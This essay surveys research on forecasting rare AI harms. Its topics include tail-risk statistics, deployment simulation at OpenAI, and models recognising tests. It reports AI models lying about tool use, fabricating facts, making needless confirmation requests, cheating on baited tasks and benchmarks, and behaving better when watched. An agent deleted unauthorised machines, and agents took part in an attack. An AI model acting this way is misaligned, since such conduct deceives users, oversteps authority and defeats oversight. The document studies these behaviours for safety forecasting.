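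A model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. A single run shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, but the elicitation probability distinguishes a query that produces it once in 1,000 runs from one that produces it once in a billion, even if both look safe in an ordinary test.

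Most of the danger comes from the few worst queries, so the method studies how quickly the worst gets worse as the number of queries grows. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records, suggests a pattern. If p is a query's elicitation probability, its score is

s = −ln(−ln p)

and among the highest scores,

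ln(share of queries that score above s) ≈ a × s + b

The researchers fit this straight line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it. With each tenfold increase in queries, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks in size by the same proportion. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the tenth-riskiest has an elicitation probability of 10^−4 and the riskiest has one of 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk in size by a quarter, from −4 to −3. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 10^−2.25, or 0.6%, and the riskiest of a million will have one of about 5%.

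To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 attempts to extract instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a small sample to forecast the worst attempt in a much larger one, then compared the forecast with the actual worst. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* reports its most favorable result for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, which were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all combinations of sample sizes, including some that started from only 100 queries, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large, although mostly among tiny probabilities.

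When the method was wrong, it usually overestimated the risk, which is the safer error. It underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard bell-shaped curve to all the scores. The difference matters most in forecasts of how common dangerous queries will be, where the new method was typically wrong by a factor of 6 or 7 and the simpler one by a factor of at least 2,000.

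Jones and colleagues also forecast misaligned choices. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But choosing between two answers is very different from acting as an agent with access to a payment system.

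All these forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries, and the test queries came from the same source as the later ones. Real attackers change their approach when it fails, and customers find new uses for a product. A developer can partly account for new uses by replaying real past conversations with an unreleased model, a method known as deployment simulation, but it can't replay requests that nobody has made yet.

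### Rare answers to the same question

The main practical obstacle is the amount of computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided this by calculating the chance of one harmful sentence or keyword, which misses every other way of giving the same information. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measures the chance of any answer that a judge model would classify as harmful.

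Testing a model with one answer per request can miss many requests that it will sometimes answer harmfully. Researchers gave five small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, using its most likely words, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. More attempts could also change how the models ranked. Llama looked no worse than Qwen2.5-7B on single answers, but worse after 1,000 attempts per request.

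Asking everything 10,000 times is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used a shortcut called importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often. They then collected its answers and corrected for the alteration:

weight of an answer = its probability under the real model / its probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to give a certain harmful answer, each appearance of that answer in the unsafe version's output counts as a thousandth. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the real model would give a harmful answer. The method matched estimates that needed 10 to 20 times as many answers, and it could detect a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

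More efficient measurements let the researchers test how much wording matters. They had another model rephrase each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful response, but a rephrasing with the same meaning raised that to 19%. A harmless result on one wording is therefore poor evidence of how a model will respond to customers who word the request differently.

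Measurements over many wordings were more useful. Angell and colleagues estimated the harm probabilities for 30% of the rephrased requests and used them to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good results. This was an easy version of the problem, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and the researchers split the rephrasings at random, so both groups would have contained versions of the same requests. The researchers also left out reasoning models and multi-turn conversations, so their results don't apply directly to agents.

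The firm can't use importance sampling unless it has the model's weights, but it can apply the underlying idea. It could pick the 20 most dangerous of its 400 tasks, reword each a few times, and run every version repeatedly in a copy of its payment system, instead of running all 400 once each. This would reveal failures that a single run is likely to miss, but it wouldn't measure the harm rate for ordinary work, because the firm chose the tasks for their danger.

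### Measuring tendencies instead of counting failures

A harm rate depends on the mix of tasks tested, so it may not hold for a different mix. Psychologists deal with a similar problem by estimating a trait from a person's test answers and using it to predict behaviour elsewhere. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried this with AI models in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*. They distinguish a capability, where more is always better, from a propensity, where both too much and too little can cause failure.

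Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless model takes the long shot, which is worth $5 on average, and an overcautious one takes the certain $10. A model in between takes the second option, worth $15. Each task therefore has an ideal band, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and a model whose propensity is θ succeeds with a chance proportional to

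σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and a sets how sharply success falls away outside the band. The firm's agent has a band too. If it is too willing to act, it will make payments that nobody authorised, and if it is too hesitant, it will leave the bills unpaid.

The researchers measured four propensities in twelve models: preferring red over blue, avoiding risk, being introverted, and answering questions beyond the model's knowledge. Without instructions, the models differed considerably, and Llama 3.2 was far more inclined to take risks than the rest. A system prompt could usually shift a propensity in either direction, and the measured result closely matched the instruction. This is another reason to discard all or part of a system's record when an operator changes its instructions.

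They then tested whether the idea helps predict success on six existing sets of questions, including law school admission and civil service exams. One statistical model used only ratings of the abilities each question required. Another also used ratings of how far each question called on three of the propensities. They scored the predictions on discrimination, which is how often a prediction ranks a question the AI model gets right above one it gets wrong.

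When the statistical model had been trained on questions from the same exams, the extra ratings made no reliable difference. On an exam it hadn't been trained on, they raised the score by 0.019, or about 19 more correctly ranked pairs per 1,000. The gain appeared in 10 of 12 models and is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0068).

The gain is small, but it came on unfamiliar tasks, where a forecaster most needs one. It is only indirect evidence about forecasting harm, because the statistical model predicted correct answers rather than misconduct, and the added ratings described the questions rather than the measured traits of each AI model. Nobody has yet shown that a score for recklessness on one set of tasks predicts unauthorised payments on another.

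### A million runs of one model

The calculations for clean records treat each task as independent evidence, but all runs of one agent use the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If a certain invoice layout makes the agent pay the wrong supplier, it will tend to do so in every office that receives such an invoice. Treating tasks as independent would be reasonable for a million human bookkeepers, whose mistakes would mostly be unrelated because each has their own habits and weaknesses.

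Suppose the firm's agent completes 30,000 clean tasks, made up of 500 kinds of invoice processed 60 times each. If the agent handles every invoice of a given kind the same way, the firm has only 500 independent observations. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 6 harm events per 1,000 kinds of invoice. If all 30,000 tasks had been independent, the limit would have been 0.1 per 1,000 tasks.

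Real runs can differ even on the same request, which may produce a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. The earlier formula for correlated events covers runs that are neither identical nor independent. If the average correlation between runs is ρ, no number of runs gives more information than 1/ρ independent ones. At a correlation of 0.001, a million runs are equivalent to 999 independent ones, and a billion to about 1,000. Past a certain point, the firm will learn more from new kinds of task than from more runs of the same kinds.

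Correlation also changes how harm events are spread over time. Imagine an insurer that covers 1,000 firms using the same agent, each with a 0.1% chance of a harm event on any day. If the failures are independent, the insurer receives about one claim a day and practically never receives ten. If the failures all come from a shared trigger, it receives no claims for years and then 1,000 in one day. Both patterns average one claim a day, but only the second could bankrupt the insurer, and a clean record of several hundred days would give it little warning.

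Waymo has recently had this problem on a small scale. AutoSpies reports that three Waymo cars entered the same construction zone, and that the resulting recalls appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488. Agents that can communicate can also copy one another's misconduct, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. Shared software lets a developer correct every copy at once, but a bad update also reaches every customer at the same time, and none of them has a record of the new version to judge it by.

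## Forecasting a new model from its predecessor or from tests of the model itself

A new model has no record in use, so its developer has to forecast its behavior from other evidence. The easiest forecast to make is the predecessor rate, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the one it replaces. The developer can also give the new model difficult test prompts and count its failures, or use deployment simulation, which takes real conversations that users had with the old model and has the new model respond instead.

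Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), who work at OpenAI, compared all three forecasts on the company's models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They could check the forecasts because OpenAI, unlike outsiders, can see how its models behave after release.

### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages to the old model, keep the conversation leading up to each one, and discard everything after it.
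2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. Have an automated auditor search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each kind, which here means written instructions to another model, and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

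To avoid forecasting that a misbehaviour will never occur just because the sample contained none, the researchers added half an event to each count:

forecast rate = (flagged replies + 0.5) / (all replies + 1)

With no flagged replies in 200,000, the forecast is 0.25 per 100,000.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest conduct, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done.

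The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, developers who build on OpenAI's models, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The main results are therefore about chatbots and apply only loosely to agents, such as one that pays a firm's invoices.

OpenAI's own model, GPT-5, graded both the forecasts and the outcomes. Using the same grader for both makes the comparison between methods fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies, the forecast and the observed rate will still match, but both will be half the true rate.

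### Simulation against the predecessor rate

The main test was GPT-5.4, because the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at how the model had behaved in use. These are some of the results, in flagged replies per 100,000:

| Misbehaviour | Predecessor rate (GPT-5.2) | Simulation | Observed (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
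| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation came closer than the predecessor rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66). The study therefore does not support the researchers' main hypothesis that simulation is more accurate.

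The scoring rule measures how improbable each forecast made the observed count, so large misses on common misbehaviours affect the score most. Simulation did much better than the predecessor rate on lying about tools, but lost that advantage on fabricated facts and calculator hacking. It would have had the better average if fabricated facts were excluded. Other measures also show little difference between the methods. The median error, calculated from the published rates, was about 1.5-fold for both, though the worst miss was 21-fold for simulation and about fivefold for the predecessor rate.

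Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and observed rates across three releases, measured on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and tend to remain so from one release to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with observed rates is about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for the predecessor rate.

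Simulation did better where behaviour changed. It beat the predecessor rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate rose or fell at least 1.5-fold between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but in only 3 of the other 9. Splitting the categories this way favours simulation in the first group, because the predecessor rate is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in every category there. Forecasters also can't make this split before release, when nobody knows which rates will change.

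Before release, a forecaster can see where the simulation disagrees with the predecessor rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by at least 1.5-fold in eight categories. The simulation was closer to the actual rate in four of them and further from it in the other four. Williams and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it follows from their published rates. It suggests that a surprising simulation result should prompt more testing before anyone relies on it.

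Some of the false alarms came from a constant bias in the simulation. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.2, they found 37.6 harassing replies per 100,000, although the real rate was 56.0. The simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, which looks like a large improvement on 56.0 but is almost no change from 37.6. A forecaster can remove this kind of bias by simulating both models:

forecast = predecessor rate × (new model's simulated rate / old model's simulated rate)

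For harassment, this gives 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6, or 54.4, which is much closer to the observed 63.4. Similarly, if a developer's old agent had a real rate of 1.2 harm events per 1,000 tasks, and a replay of the same tasks produced 40 harm events from the old agent and 20 from the new one, the forecast for the new agent would be 0.6 per 1,000. But in the nine categories for which the study gives the necessary figures, the correction does better than the uncorrected simulation in four, worse in four and the same in one.

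The researchers registered their first set of forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April 2026, after the release but a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. Later they found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured simulation. The main finding held in all three versions of the analysis. Simulation did better than the predecessor rate in 11, 12 and 11 of the 20 categories, and its average was never significantly better.

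### Simulation against difficult test prompts

OpenAI's usual tests of harmful content use prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. They exaggerate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. GPT-5.4 failed 5.7% of the prompts about hate, but only 0.039% of its real replies were hateful. To turn test results into forecasts, the researchers fitted a line for each category to the results of three earlier models:

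log(rate in use) = a × log(failure rate on the test) + b

The method fits a line to only three points, and it can fail badly when a model does well on the tests. GPT-5.4 passed every test prompt about non-violent wrongdoing, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The observed rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0.

Simulation was closer in 6 of the 9 categories that the test prompts cover (p = 0.047). The researchers caution against treating this as confirmation, because they had corrected an error in the test-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes. In the forecasts they registered before release, simulation was closer in 7 of the 9, but its average advantage was weaker and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

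Simulation's clearest advantage was in predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases, the categories covered by both methods had 13 changes in rate of at least 1.5-fold. Simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%), while the test prompts did so for 7 (54%). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives these percentages but omits the predecessor's rate, which was harder to beat.

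Three of the six cases the test prompts got wrong were in extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. In the ten cases where the prompts predicted a rise or fall, they were right seven times and simulation nine times. Extremism is also so rare that some of the changes could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000 amounts to about two replies in a sample of 200,000. When small changes are included, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the test prompts in 16.

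Prompts chosen because old models failed them are good for checking whether a developer has fixed old faults, but less useful for finding new ones. For example, GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the prompts about violent wrongdoing, but the rate in real use fell from 35.2 per 100,000 with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1.

### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

GPT-5.1 introduced a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. It was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their automated auditor found the fault in a simulation of GPT-5.1, so the method would have given OpenAI a warning before release. But this is only one success, and it involved a fairly common fault that the researchers already knew about.

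The method then did worst on the same fault, calculator hacking. For GPT-5.4, simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2. The predecessor's rate of 11.0 was also too low as a forecast, but by much less. Anyone relying on the simulation would have expected calculator hacking to become much rarer, but it became about three times as common.

To explain such misses, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. With the model and the traffic both correct, any remaining error must come from the simulated environment or from chance. The full error is then the product of two ratios:

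forecast / observed = (simulated on old traffic / simulated on new traffic) × (simulated on new traffic / observed)

The first ratio measures the effect of using conversations from the old model's users, and the second measures the effect of an imperfect simulation. If old traffic makes a misbehaviour look 1.5 times as common as it is, and a poor imitation of the browser halves the estimate, the forecast will be 0.75 times the true rate. The two errors partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation was realistic.

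Most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, came mainly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from what ChatGPT runs on. They say they have since corrected this. This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what its users will ask.

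Traffic affects the rate of misbehaviour even when the model stays the same. In the typical category, the rate varied more within a single model's deployment than between successive models. The change of model mattered more only in the categories with the largest swings. OpenAI also changed system prompts during these periods, so users' requests don't explain all the variation. Because the predecessor's rate varies over its deployment, a forecaster should probably take it from the most recent weeks. The researchers sampled from much longer periods and later concluded that recent conversations might have worked better.

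### Whether models recognise the simulation

To see whether simulation reduces evaluation awareness, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of conventional tests, the rate ranged from 98.9% to 100%. GPT-5.2 seemed to rely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

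The researchers also used a model to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for signs that GPT-5.2 was thinking about how it was being overseen. They found such signs in 0.12% of real replies, 0.08% of simulated ones, and 0.8% to 76% of replies in conventional tests. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test appeared in 0.018% of real replies and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of replies in a set of tests for scheming.

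These results make simulated behaviour easier to trust, but they don't explain why simulation beat the difficult test prompts. Those prompts also come from real conversations, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that tests of this kind don't have the recognition problem. Simulation more likely did better because of how OpenAI selected the prompts.

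### Replaying the work of agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the files and systems the agent acted on have since changed. Running an unreleased model on the real systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. The researchers therefore had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex.

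To measure realism, the researchers gave another model a real ending and a simulated ending of the same session and had it pick the real one. If the simulation were perfect, it would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had no extra resources, and 49.5% of the time when the simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

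This is a large improvement, but convincing sessions can still give inaccurate harm rates. A more direct check is to simulate an existing model and compare the result with its known rate of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that simulated and real rates for GPT-5.4 in Codex were "just about" within the margin of error. The firm in our example could ask its agent's developer for the same check on unauthorised payments and deletions. If replaying the old agent's work doesn't reproduce its real rates, the firm would have little reason to trust a replay with the new agent.

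### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can replay public conversations in place of OpenAI's private ones. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with users who agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

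A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), added two older models and found a wider spread of errors. About 95% of its forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. Forecasts this imprecise can separate common faults from rare ones, but they can't establish whether a rate is acceptable. Tests using WildChat conversations also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about its real rate, although the conversations were more than a year older than the model.

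Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents as in the other categories. The six include lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. A few very large errors may explain much of that gap, because the average errors in both studies are modest. But WildChat is clearly unsuitable for forecasting how agents behave, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages and 3% consist of a single greeting.

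Public conversations also allow comparisons between developers. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four laboratories and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. They then compared the resulting ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to draw out serious misconduct. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way.

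The rankings from everyday chats and artificial stress tests are surprisingly similar. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs serious misconduct. Their more cautious explanation is that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, neither ranking would be good evidence about rare and serious harm. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer the names of some models in the Petri results from their release dates.

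Another weakness is that an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's products, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to "marking its own homework." When they repeated the ranking with a different judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But the second judge, o3, was also an OpenAI model, so the check would not have revealed a bias that the company's models share.

### Simulation in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI now uses deployment simulation in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), from April, called the method experimental and warned of significant biases. By July, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presented forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, based on simulations of both Sol and GPT-5.5. It predicted about 40% more disallowed sexual content (from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies), about 30% fewer false claims of finished work,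 and no calculator hacking.

The July card also compares a simulation of GPT-5.5 with the model's real conduct. The median error was 1.2-fold for harmful content and 1.5-fold for misaligned behaviour. But OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance would produce it less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories. With 20 categories, that rule would flag about two changes even if nothing had changed.

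OpenAI could not check the forecasts it had made for GPT-5.5, because it had since altered the simulation too much. This undermines one of the method's main attractions, that anyone can compare the forecast with the outcome. A developer that keeps improving its method should keep running the old version until it has checked that version's forecasts.

The card's forecast for coding agents is closer to the firm's concerns. Simulation indicated that seriously unwanted actions would be more frequent with Sol than with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's internal work, and monitoring of real internal use found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the processes running on them and removed files. The forecast was good, but it was not based only on the predecessor's traffic, because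 part of the work replayed in the simulation came from an earlier version of Sol.

OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Astra produced about half as many high-severity flags as Sol. But OpenAI also says that Astra is less monitorable, meaning its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Graders for misaligned behaviour read that reasoning, so flags could have fallen partly because the graders miss more misconduct.

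Deployment simulation is also unsuited to very rare harms. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a chatbot that answers 100 million messages a day would still misbehave 500 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million conversations. Extreme-value forecasts can estimate the risk of rarer failures, but not of those that none of the old conversations would provoke.

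For example, when OpenAI published the July card, it had never seen GPT-5.6 Sol reach the highest severity level, which it reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. That same month, agents running on Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face. A replay of OpenAI employees' coding sessions was unlikely to reproduce the unusual conditions behind that attack.

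## When good past behaviour is weak evidence

Trials, benchmarks and monitored use record how a system behaves while someone is watching. A forecaster who uses this record to predict unmonitored behaviour assumes the system will behave the same way when no one is watching. A clean record gives little support to that assumption if an unsafe system would also have behaved well under the same conditions.

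In the taxicab problem, a witness who would have said "blue" whatever the cab's colour would tell us nothing, and the chance of a blue cab would stay at 15%. Likewise, a clean record favours "this system is safe" over "this system behaves well only while watched" only if the two predict different records. In odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds of a switch = old odds × (chance of this record with a switch / chance of this record without one)

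where a switch means that the system behaves worse when it thinks nobody is watching.

Suppose that an agent's record supports a rate of 2 harm events per 100,000 tasks. The forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent behaves well only when observed, and would otherwise cause 100 per 100,000. If such an agent always knows when someone is watching, it will produce the same record as a consistently good one. The ratio in the formula is then 1, and the 5% stays at 5% however long the record grows. The forecast for unwatched use is

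0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 100 = 6.9 per 100,000

This is more than three times the recorded rate, and most of it comes from a possibility that the record did nothing to test.

A record becomes much more informative if the agent sometimes mistakes a test for unwatched use. These figures assume a record of 100,000 tasks with two harm events:

| Share of watched tasks the agent mistakes for unwatched ones | Chance of a switch after the record | Forecast for unwatched use, per 100,000 |
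|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6.9 |
| 1% | 4.2% | 6.1 |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| 10% | 0.01% | 2.0 |

An agent that behaves worse when it thinks it is unwatched, and that mistakes one in ten watched tasks for unwatched ones, would cause about 12 harm events in 100,000 watched tasks, so a record of two practically rules it out. But an agent that behaves well whenever it is unsure could leave a clean record even if it often can't tell whether it is being watched. It would also behave well in real work that looks like a test, so the forecast of 100 harm events per 100,000 tasks would be too high for it.

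### Recognising a test

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use, but far from perfect. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts of tests and real use and asked 12 models which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

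Some of the models' apparent skill at spotting tests depends on the transcripts. All the models in one comparison rated Claude's real conversations as more natural than those of other models, and which model produced a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in ratings. The researchers also had to ask the models whether they were seeing a test, and a model that can spot one when asked may never consider the possibility while working.

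The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts a model's unprompted remarks about being tested, much as Williams and colleagues did, but warns that a lack of such remarks isn't evidence that a model is unaware. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and deployment prompts, though this difference doesn't necessarily affect what a model does. Still, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe.

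More realistic tests, such as deployment simulation, make it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that some recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the worst risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model given one could reasonably suspect a test.

### Acting differently because of it

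To find out whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers need to alter that recognition while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and OpenAI did this in 2025 in tests of covert actions. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises their finding that explicit reasoning about being tested can reduce covert actions, and that removing this reasoning can increase them.

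Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test in Claude Opus 4.6. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports modest increases in some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions, and limited effects elsewhere. The increases are hard to interpret because recognising a possible test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. If so, suppressing that recognition would also make the model worse at refusing real misuse.

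The researcher peralice reported a larger effect in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026). The study gave Anthropic's models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, then added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single environment, so peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader, despite cheating very little in most of the baited tasks. If the model also recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 4.1% cheating rate there probably underestimates how often it would cheat in ordinary work.

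Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2 suggest that awareness of being tested often affects the model's choices. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge model concluded from Mythos's internal activity that this awareness had shaped a concrete choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the system card contains almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. A forecaster therefore can't use the 43% figure to adjust a prediction.

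Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they behaved in comparable real situations. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although the tests and real cases were only approximately matched.

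The likely explanation is that the models misjudged what the test was for. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their work, which would be a reason to ignore a suspicious warning. Hsu and Arnesen then varied the instructions. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its success rate, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

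OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* also reports that models with better scores on this test still tended to behave better in real use. The test could therefore distinguish somewhat between models, even though its rates were badly calibrated. A buyer could use it to help choose between two models, but would need to measure the gap between test and real-use rates on earlier models before turning a score into a forecast. The correction would be rough, because the gaps ranged from 10 to 37 points.

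Grading can also make behaviour worse. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on tasks it could cheat on. The model still refused an ordinary user's request for help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic's researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. A test with a visible grader would overstate this model's danger in ordinary conversation. However, a customer that automatically scores its agents' work might recreate the conditions in which the model misbehaves.

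A model that recognises a test can also get a score that overstates its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and obtained the benchmark's answers. Its score in those cases did not show how well it would find information for a customer.

### How much comfort to take from the lack of known switches

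Sceptics can reply that all this evidence comes from contrived tests, and that few systems in real use have been found to behave well only while watched. Some studies support them. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one that measured the compliance gap in 25 models, which is the difference between how often a model complies when it thinks its answers are being observed and when it doesn't. Only five models had a gap of more than 1%. The paper also cites a study that found models' explicit remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

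Other studies find that the gap is common. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, by Fadelli, describes an experiment in which 10 models faced everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value such as sympathy. Cues that someone might monitor their answers raised compliance with the rule by an average of about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. Breaking such a rule is often harmless, and the models were choosing between two answers rather than doing a job. Still, about a quarter of the variation was specific to particular pairings of model and value, which suggests that a forecaster should test whether the particular model behaves differently when watched, and do so for the particular harm being forecast.

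The 5% in the worked example is thus a guess, though not an absurd one. Five models in 25 is 20%, but a gap just over 1% is much milder than a fiftyfold rise in harm. Since the right number can't be determined from the record, the forecaster should try several. The forecast for unwatched use is 3.0 per 100,000 at 1% and 21.6 per 100,000 at 20%.

The lack of known cases in which a model switched from good to bad behaviour in real use can rule out some possibilities. Ordinary work has few of the signs that give tests away, so a model that behaved well only when it saw those signs would start to misbehave after release, and someone would probably notice. But developers monitor much of that use, and a model that behaved well only when monitored would have as clean a record after release as it had in tests.

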